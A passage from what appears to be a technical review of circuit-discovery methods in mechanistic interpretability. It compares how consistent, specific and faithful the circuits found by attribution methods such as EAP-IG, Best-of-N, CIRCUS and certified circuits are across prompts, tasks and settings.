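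Neuron circuits are much more specific. The neurons that recur across a task's prompts are a small part of any one prompt's circuit, but removing them lowers accuracy on that task far more than removing another task's recurring neurons does. The circuits of different tasks barely overlap, except for those of the two halves of ARC.

The table may overstate how necessary component circuits are. The EAP-IG circuit for addition in Llama 3.2 3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so none are left for a random set with the same mix of components. Li and Subramani don't explain how they handled this. If the random set had too few MLP blocks, it probably did too little damage, making the circuit look more necessary than it is. The specificity gap doesn't use a random set, so it doesn't have this problem.

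For IOI, Li and Subramani also built circuits in Gemma 2 2B from the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. Removing the task circuit, the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts, left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top 10% of features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt. They don't mention comparing the second removal with removing random features, but the first result alone seems hard to reconcile with the idea that the task circuit is the mechanism.

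Features did not resolve the trade-off between consistency and specificity. In Gemma 2 2B, mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while components had at least 91% reuse on every task. Most of the features' advantage over neurons in reuse came from the addition task. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and had a tenth as many nodes.

### Changing K, P and the method

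Components are reused more than neurons under most settings, though the amount of reuse varies considerably. Increasing K from 10% to 30% raises median component reuse under EAP-IG to 98.0%. Increasing P lowers mean component reuse to 60.8% at P = 85% and 38.5% at P = 100%. Neuron reuse drops below 2% at P = 75% and is practically zero at 85%. A claim that a model "reuses the same circuit" therefore needs to be accompanied by both the component and neuron reuse figures.

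Larger neuron circuits are less specific. At K = 30%, the gap shrinks from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. Component circuits show almost no gap from K = 5% upwards in most cases, but at K = 1% the circuit for addition is specific in most models. At P = 100%, removing the components that are in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit lowers accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing such components harms other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

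Setting a node to zero may put the model in a state it never reaches on its own, so Li and Subramani repeated the tests, this time replacing each node's activation with its average on corrupted prompts. The effect sizes changed, but the conclusion stayed the same. For components, the drops in accuracy under the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of 0.97, and EAP-IG's specificity gap rose only from 0.7 to 1.6 points. For neurons, the gap rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points.

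The attribution method makes a much larger difference. At the component level, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Differences in circuit size can't explain the low figure. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, the two methods give circuits of 24 and 18 components, which could have an index as high as 0.75. Much of the overlap between EAP-IG circuits comes from MLP blocks that nearly all of them contain. But RelP circuits for two different tasks also overlap more than the two methods' circuits for the same task, with an index of about 0.38.

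A component circuit therefore depends on the choice of method at least as much as on the choice of task. Both methods are meant to estimate the effect of patching a node, so their disagreement makes it harder to infer the mechanism from a list of nodes.

### One task, several mechanisms

Low reuse could mean that attribution is noisy, or that the model really handles similar prompts differently. To test the second possibility, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, checked whether a circuit for one version of a task also works on another. Their circuits keep the top 5% of connections between components. Faithfulness is 1 if the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the same with the circuit alone as with the full model, and 0 if the lead is no larger than with everything patched.

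The study used 32 versions of four tasks, with changes such as three people instead of two, a passive sentence, or letters instead of names. A circuit was computed for each version from 600 prompts. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs of versions to compare.

| Task | Circuits work both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding what is in a named box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
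| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transfer in both directions in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs, but 101 of those pairs come from the box task, so the total mostly describes that task. In one version of the task, the model must name the first object in a list, and in another, the eighth. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own version and 0.27 on the other.

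A failure in only one direction is harder to interpret, because the mechanism for three people may include everything needed for two. The smaller circuit would then fail on the harder prompts even though it is part of the same mechanism. The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms.

Overlap alone would not have revealed most of these failures. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that work both ways, 0.55 for pairs that work one way, and 0.45 for pairs that work neither way. Two circuits can share many connections but differ in the few that are necessary for a new version.

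A faithful circuit can also combine unrelated mechanisms. Rai and colleagues computed one circuit for Llama 3.1 8B from an equal mix of addition and box prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The separate circuits scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, but −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. High faithfulness on a dataset therefore does not show that all its prompts use the same mechanism.

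Rai and colleagues propose scoring every connection for each prompt, clustering prompts with similar scores, and computing a circuit for each cluster. In all seven pairs that failed both ways, the clusters largely separated the two versions, and in four the resulting circuits clearly covered different versions. Circuits from random groups did so in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The researchers also told the algorithm how many versions to expect, which someone with an unsorted dataset wouldn't know.

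Franco and colleagues also found groups of this kind in IOI, using ACC++, a method that traces the signals that cause an attention head to attend to a particular token. In GPT-2, the circuits fall into clusters, and the same head receives different signals in different clusters. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, is instead sensitive to smaller changes of wording. When they translated the IOI prompts into other languages, the circuits used largely the same components but often different signals. Comparisons that only count shared nodes, including the one by Li and Subramani, miss such differences, because two circuits can have a Jaccard index near 1 and still pass different information between the same components.

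### Circuits that answer one question

Wu and Barez look for a circuit that explains the model's answer to one question, without requiring it to work for any other. Their circuits also consist of connections, and every connection outside the circuit carries the signal from a corrupted prompt.

Applying EAP-IG directly to one prompt worked badly. In GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 connections, circuits of 1,000 connections from single IOI prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while one circuit computed from the whole dataset recovered about 65%. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, circuits in Llama 3.2 1B needed about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 connections to beat a random selection. Wu and Barez attribute the poor results to noisy gradients and to scoring each connection separately, although connections work in combination.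 Averaging over a whole dataset removes some of this noise.

Their remedy, Best-of-N, starts with up to nine paraphrases of each question. They score all connections once for each wording, including the original, which gives up to ten circuits of the same size. They then test each circuit on the original question and keep the one that comes closest to the full model. Another language model wrote the paraphrases for the exam questions. For IOI they used other prompts from the dataset, with different names, and for arithmetic they changed the order of the numbers.

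They measure closeness by normalised deviation faithfulness:

NDF = 1 − min(|(L_model − L_circuit) / (L_model − L_corrupted)|, 1)

L is the lead of the right answer over the wrong ones. If the lead is 4 in the full model and 0 on the corrupted prompt, a circuit with a lead of 3 has an NDF of 0.75, and so does a circuit with a lead of 5. The older score, which Rai and colleagues use, would give the second circuit 1.25. That score is especially erratic when the model does almost as well on the corrupted prompt as on the original, because the denominator is then close to zero.

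On nine MMLU subjects, Best-of-N circuits with 5,000 connections, 1.3% of the total, reached an average NDF of about 0.6. Plain EAP-IG needed about 200,000 connections, or 52%, for the same score. In Llama 3 8B, 5,000 connections were 0.3% of the total and gave an average NDF of 0.4. Best-of-N also did better than plain EAP-IG on IOI, arithmetic and the harder half of ARC. An NDF of 0.6 means that the lead was off by 40% of the possible range on average, not that the circuit answers 60% of the questions correctly.

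Choosing the best of ten circuits by the same score that is reported raises that score, as it did in SPADE's search for pruning ratios. Wu and Barez checked for this effect by choosing the best of ten random circuits. On astronomy, the best random circuit's score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections, so luck alone can't explain the result for small circuits.

A second check is less convincing. They removed the query circuit and found that the remaining connections had a very low NDF, which they take as evidence that the circuit is necessary. But the remaining connections also scored low when they removed an unfaithful circuit found by plain EAP-IG, so the low score can't support the query circuit.

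On IOI, the circuits from different wordings are clearly related, but more than half of the connections in each can differ. Seven circuits of 500 connections each had 66 connections in common. One circuit came from a randomly chosen prompt, five from other prompts used as its paraphrases, and one from the whole dataset. Between 30% and 50% of a query circuit's connections also appeared in the dataset's circuit. The average Jaccard index was about 0.3, compared with about 0.01 for random circuits of this size.

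On the astronomy questions, adding random noise to the scores or randomly swapping 10% or 30% of the connections also sometimes produced small faithful circuits, though paraphrases worked better. Several different circuits can evidently come close to the model's answer, and Best-of-N returns whichever candidate comes closest. Khakzar and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the selection compares only final outputs. Using signals from a corrupted prompt instead of zeros keeps the model in a more normal state, but it doesn't guarantee that the selected circuit is the one the model used.

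Some evidence suggests that a high NDF indicates more than a matching output. Wu and Barez took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 Small strongly favoured the stereotypical gender, and switched off gender-related features found through either the best or the worst of ten circuits. Switching off features from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst. The reduction per feature was also about five times as large, so the difference wasn't only due to the number of features. All the prompts had at least one circuit with an NDF above 0.8, so the result may not hold for prompts where even the best circuit is poor.

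### Attribution graphs and their thresholds

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build their circuits from learned features in a substitute for part of the model. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reads the residual stream at each layer and tries to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks. Each feature can contribute to its own layer and all later ones. Training minimises two terms:

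Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

In the first term, y is the output of an MLP block and ŷ is the transcoder's reproduction of it. The second term penalizes active features, where a is a feature's activation and ‖W‖ is the size of its output weights. The constant c sets how quickly the penalty levels off. Raising λ leaves fewer features active and usually makes the reproduction less accurate.

Swapping the MLP blocks for the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. To explain one prompt, they build a local version of the replacement model that adds back the transcoder's errors and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. Its output on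 that prompt matches the original model's exactly.

An exact match guaranteed by construction is not evidence for the explanation, as with the frozen pathways of Khakzar and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and test the mechanism by changing features and checking whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. They report that the responses generally matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. The graph also can't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another, because the attention patterns are fixed.

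The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge's weight is its source's activation times the direct, linear effect of one unit of that activation on the target. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. With their default settings, the pruned graph has about a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which a person has to group before reading them.

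A common rule is to rank the features by influence and keep adding them until their combined share reaches a threshold. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses 0.95 by default. If six features have shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4%, a threshold of 0.80 keeps the first three and a threshold of 0.95 keeps the first five. If the shares come from the unpruned graph, the larger set contains the smaller one. A lower threshold can hide a weak but important path, but unlike SPADE's pruning, it can't change the activations or create a new route. The threshold still affects the Jaccard index between two prompts' graphs.

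Training the transcoder differently can change its features. Recent tests use two scores to measure part of this dependence. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes through features rather than errors. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens, with more weight on influential nodes.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses 100 prompts to compare several ways of limiting the number of active features. With 360 active features per token, the replacement score was 0.577 when each layer had its own fixed number and 0.617 when the layers shared one total. Completeness rose only from 0.894 to 0.902. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes software for training transcoders, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Its set-up was different, so the gap doesn't show that the software produces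 better graphs.

The choice of transcoder can reverse a comparison with plain neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested graphs on 30 prompts with the same number of active units, within the range of 10 to 100 used in practice. The publicly released Gemma Scope transcoders had a higher replacement score than the model's own neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of top features did not. A study that used only one kind of transcoder could therefore have reached either conclusion about whether learned features are worth training.

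These scores measure how much of the computation a graph leaves to errors. Two transcoders could both score 0.6 and still divide the same prompt into different features and paths. To measure agreement, researchers would have to train several transcoders with different seeds and penalties, match their features by what activates them, and compare the paths for the same prompt. Li and Subramani work mainly with neurons, partly because of doubts about the consistency of learned features. Neurons stay the same from one analysis to the next.

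## What should be believed when different settings give different circuits?

Most studies of how circuits vary look for one circuit that explains a whole set of prompts, so they apply to explanations of single examples mainly by analogy. Averaging over prompts to find a task circuit hides the fact that an edge (a connection between two components) matters for one prompt and not for another, which may be the most important finding when explaining a single prompt. Two of the studies below also analyze individual prompts, and their results apply more directly.

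### How much the circuits vary

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. The target is each edge's average effect over all possible prompts for a task, but researchers can measure it on only some of them. A selection rule then keeps or drops each edge based on the estimates. It can keep one edge and drop another whose estimate is nearly equal, so small errors in the estimates can change the circuit a lot.

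They first measured the effects exactly, by patching every edge of GPT-2 Small separately for each prompt in two tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. With EAP, a fast approximation that uses a single gradient, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise. The exact effects vary because the prompts and their corrupted versions differ. Once both are fixed, an edge's effect is a definite number, and an explanation of that prompt should reflect it.

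They then ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using changed sets of prompts for IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than, a task where the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
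|---|---|---|
| Redrawn from the same set, with repeats | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New sets from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Redrawing the same prompts changes the circuit more than using new prompts does, which is odd. The rows aren't fully comparable, because the agreement task has no paraphrases. For IOI in the base version of Llama, the average error was 0.66 with redrawn prompts but about 0.15 in the other two tests, so something besides the redrawing must have differed.

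Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under redrawing is at least 0.8. Only one of eight combinations of model and task, subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, met this threshold. Its index was 1.00, but the circuit found with the standard settings had just one edge.

Changing the settings can change the circuit even when the prompts stay the same. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the method for Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama. The median circuit, which serves as the reference, had 28 edges and came from summing each edge's scores over the prompts and patching with average activations. Another version took each edge's median score over the prompts and patched with activations from the corrupted prompt. It gave a circuit of 10 edges, whose Jaccard index with the reference was only 0.086, although the two circuits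 had almost the same error (0.20 and 0.19).

An index of 0.086 means these circuits share three edges. The index is low partly because the circuits differ in size, which caps it at 0.36. Changing only the patching gave a circuit of 16 edges, all of them among the 28. The switch from sum to median therefore caused most of the disagreement. This makes sense if edges matter on only some prompts, because an edge with a large effect on a third of the prompts can have a high sum and a median of zero.

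The similar errors may mean that none of these circuits explains much, rather than that quite different circuits explain the model equally well. On IOI in the same model, circuits with 3 and 12 edges both had an error of 0.69. Keeping so few edges may barely change the output from what it is when every edge is patched. The comparison doesn't include an empty circuit, which would show whether this is true.

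The choice of edges is still far from arbitrary. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, 330 circuits together contained only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. But according to their list of the most common edges, only four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### Reducing the noise in the scores

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a more accurate score called CEAP. It uses the same gradients as EAP-IG, but instead of multiplying their average by the total change in activation, it weights each one by the change during its own step:

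CEAP score = Σ (gradient at the start of a step) × (change in activation during that step)

In the earlier example, an activation rose from 0 to 3 but stopped affecting the output above 1, so its true effect was 1. If the activation rises unevenly, through 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1 and 3, the gradients for the five steps are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies their average, 0.8, by the total change of 3 and gets 2.4. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in its own step and adds the results, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, to get 1.

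Wu and colleagues prove that if a network's output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always gives the larger absolute score to the branch whose patching would change the output more. EAP-IG doesn't always do this. The proof does not cover networks that combine branches in more complicated ways, as language models do.

The test of CEAP compared the circuits found from four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000. Across four models and three tasks, these circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. CEAP therefore improved stability, but it did not consistently improve faithfulness.

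A better score can't remove differences that come from the model itself. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The prompts were written from various sentence templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits were similar within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

In one example, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" was used on "The teachers the parent". The two prompts' circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.126. On the second prompt, the right verb form led by 12 percentage points in the full model and by 7 with the prompt's own circuit, but trailed by 22 with the first prompt's circuit.

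They conclude that a borrowed circuit can push the model in the opposite direction. The example shows that the circuit fails to transfer, much as a SPADE trace made for one photo fails on another, but it doesn't quite show that the circuit pushes the model the other way. Every edge outside the circuit carries the signal from a corrupted prompt that requires the other verb form, so the model would favour the wrong verb even if the circuit transmitted nothing.

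Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. Training a model with mostly zero weights didn't increase the overlap between circuits for different templates. On a Python task about closing quotation marks, the average overlap index was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model with similar test loss. On a task about "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 in both. Models with still fewer nonzero weights had more overlap between templates, but also between unrelated tasks.

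Faithfulness scores for single prompts also need care. For one prompt, the circuit's deviation from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. Such extreme values mostly came from the near-zero denominators described earlier, on prompts where the corruption barely changed the full model's output. Ranking single-prompt explanations by this score would partly rank the prompts by how strongly the model responded to them.

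### Keeping the edges that recur

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, accepts that the settings are partly arbitrary and looks for edges that survive many of them. The method starts from the attribution graph of one prompt, so it applies directly to single examples. It prunes the graph under several combinations of node and edge thresholds, then records the share of combinations that keep each edge. Edges kept by every combination are "core", other edges kept by at least half are "contingent", and the rest are "noise".

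If the combinations simply run from strict to loose, and every looser setting keeps all the edges of the stricter ones, the core is just the result of the strictest setting. To avoid this, Parekh pairs a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, and a loose node threshold with a strict edge threshold.

Across nine combinations of settings, the graphs for the same prompt had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 in Gemma 2 2B (50 prompts) and 0.35 in Llama 3.2 1B (20 prompts). The core was about one-fortieth the size of the set of edges that survived at least once. According to Parekh, it retained 81% of the total influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama.

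These two percentages are hard to interpret. Parekh defines retained influence as the core's share of the sum of all absolute edge weights. By that definition, an equal number of random edges, about a fortieth of the total, should retain only about a fortieth of the influence, far less than the core. Yet the core beat random edges on only 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts. In a smaller analysis, the core retained 78% of the influence and the contingent edges carried 45%, which adds up to more than 100%. At least some of these figures must have been calculated differently.

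A patching test on 20 prompts gives better evidence that the core matters. Parekh replaced the activations of its nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4 for core nodes and 6.8 for the same number of random nodes. Patching every node that survived at least once gave a shift of 34.2. Patching nodes chosen to match the core's influence scores gave a shift of only 1.6, less than for random nodes, which suggests that the influence score predicts causal effect poorly.

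The labels are stronger than the method justifies. An edge in the "noise" group may be a weak but real part of the computation, and the core edges are not guaranteed to form an unbroken path from prompt to answer. All nine combinations also prune the same graph, so a misleading transcoder feature can remain after every pruning and end up in the core.

### Guaranteeing the result against changes in the data

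Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, aim for a mathematical guarantee. They run a circuit-finding algorithm 1,000 times, and for each run they delete each example in the dataset with a fixed probability. A component enters the certified circuit if the algorithm selects it in significantly more than a chosen share of the runs, such as 95%. If the runs are too evenly divided over a component, the method abstains and leaves it out.

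For image classifiers, the deletion probability was 60%. If someone replaces one photo in the dataset, the method deletes that photo in 60% of the runs, so the replacement can affect at most the other 40%. A component that started with more than 95% of the votes therefore keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority.

In general, if p is the deletion probability and τ the required share of votes, the guarantee covers r edits as long as

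pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this holds for one edit (0.6 ≥ 0.55) but not for two (0.36 < 0.55). An edit adds, removes or replaces one example, so for ImageNet the guarantee covers one change to a set of 50 photos. For the language tasks, Anani and colleagues used deletion probabilities of 95% and 99%, which allow between 8 and 59 edits.

The paper states that the certified circuit stays the same after any such edit, but its proof covers only the majority vote. An edit could reduce a component's share of the votes from 96% to 56%. The component would still have a majority, but the method would abstain on it when run again, so the circuit would change.

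The widest guarantees also rest on very little data per run. Anani and colleagues describe training sets of 100 prompts per language task. If they used these sets, deleting 99% of the prompts would leave an average of one per run, and about 37% of the runs would have none. The certified edges would then be roughly those that recur across single-prompt circuits, but they would also depend on what the algorithm returns when it has no data.

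Certified circuits for ResNet-101 kept 34% of the channels and classified 95% of ImageNet photos correctly, while ordinary circuits kept 70% and classified 83% correctly. On ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits got 94% right and the full network got 7%. A circuit that succeeds where the network fails can't be reproducing the network's prediction, so this result is not a sign of faithfulness. The circuit for crocodiles was tested only on photos of crocodiles, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%.

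The guarantee likewise covers only stability, so an algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the same components would satisfy it for any number of edits.

To use the method on one photo, a researcher could treat SPADE's altered copies as the dataset and prune again on each random subset. With the fastest solver, 1,000 rounds would take about 50 minutes per photo. But a guarantee that covers changes to a few of the 10,240 copies would give little assurance if the copies were made in a different way.

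### Different circuits for the same computation

None of these three methods tests whether two different circuits compute different things. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a task in which the model only has to copy. For example, after A B C D … A B C, the right continuation is D. They built prompts from words in four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a control set with the natural mix of frequencies.

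One study used ACDC, which patches each edge and removes it if the output changes by less than a threshold. Three runs for each of five conditions in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between word-frequency bands, and those for rarer words were systematically larger. Someone who looked only at how much the circuits overlapped might conclude that the model copies rare words differently from common ones.

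The transfer test contradicts that conclusion. Edges found only in the circuit for one band also improved performance on the other bands. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands' circuits were enough on their own to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping tests also showed that internal activations were interchangeable between bands. Repeated runs within a single band gave different circuits too, so the search probably causes much of the difference between the bands' circuits.

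A transfer test that never finds a difference would prove little, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and giving a memorised answer after the other. In six of these models, direct ablations had already shown that the rules relied on different groups of components. The same tests then detected the difference in both structure and function.

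The result also held at the next higher and lower pruning thresholds, which changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three but the success of transfer by at most 5.5 percentage points. The transfer test can still miss small effects. Depending on the model, a circuit's advantage on its own band would have to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 points of accuracy for the test to detect it reliably. The test also can't detect differences inside a component or between positions in the prompt.

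How a circuit is tested also affects how good it looks. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, even those the algorithm removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 points. Different circuits can then look equally good because the test restores most of the network.

Their results also support the doubt about the very small circuits in the study by Méloux and colleagues. At the circuit sizes that ACDC produced, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15% of the accuracy of the larger Pythia models, while ACDC circuits recovered 79 to 99%. The ACDC circuits for the largest model had about 2,100 edges. If EAP-IG circuits need even more edges than that, two circuits with 10 and 28 edges may disagree because both leave out nearly all the important edges.

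The circuits failed to transfer between sentence templates but did transfer between word frequencies, and these results are compatible. A different sentence structure may require the model to find the subject differently, while copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one. The Jaccard index is low in both cases, and only the transfer test distinguishes them.

### What agreement and disagreement can prove

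Two circuits can also differ because the network has more than one working route. In a variation on the boat example, suppose a hull detector and a mast detector each add 1 to the total, and the network answers "boat" if the total is at least 1. For a photo showing both a hull and a mast, one pruning run may keep only the hull route and another only the mast route. The two circuits then have a Jaccard index of 0, although both routes are active in the dense model.

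| Change to the dense model | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | boat |
| Hull route cut | 1 | boat |
| Mast route cut | 1 | boat |
| Both routes cut | 0 | not a boat |

Each explanation is true but incomplete. By contrast, the route through the water detector in the earlier example is false, and cutting it in the dense model leaves the total unchanged. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to check the total as well as the label, and cut the candidate routes together as well as separately. Real networks can make this harder. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that backup attention heads contribute more when researchers switch off important ones, so the measured damage can understate what the original heads did.

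Getting the same circuit from different settings can be just as misleading. Méloux and colleagues found the same one-edge circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small every time they redrew the prompts. But a variant of EAP-IG that interpolates between activations instead of inputs gave a 21-edge circuit that did not include that edge. The error was 0.05 for the 21-edge circuit and 0.06 for the one-edge circuit. Redrawing the prompts could not have revealed the disagreement, because every redraw used the same estimator. Agreement between methods that make different approximations is better evidence, though they may still share an assumption, such as the choice of corrupted prompt.

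More data would not necessarily lead to a single answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a study by Méloux and others (2025), who listed all the valid explanations of small networks trained on logical functions. Méloux and others found several circuits that reproduced a network without error, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

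This non-uniqueness would remain even with unlimited data, but some of the variation in language models' circuits may come from small samples or crude approximations. Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable circuits are consistent with non-uniqueness but don't prove it.

For a single example, the effect of a specified intervention is definite even when different settings give different circuits. If cutting the hull route lowers the total from 2 to 1, it does so whatever threshold a researcher uses to draw the circuit. But to call the hull route "the" reason for the answer, a researcher must also show that no other route would have been enough, and in this network the mast route would have been enough.
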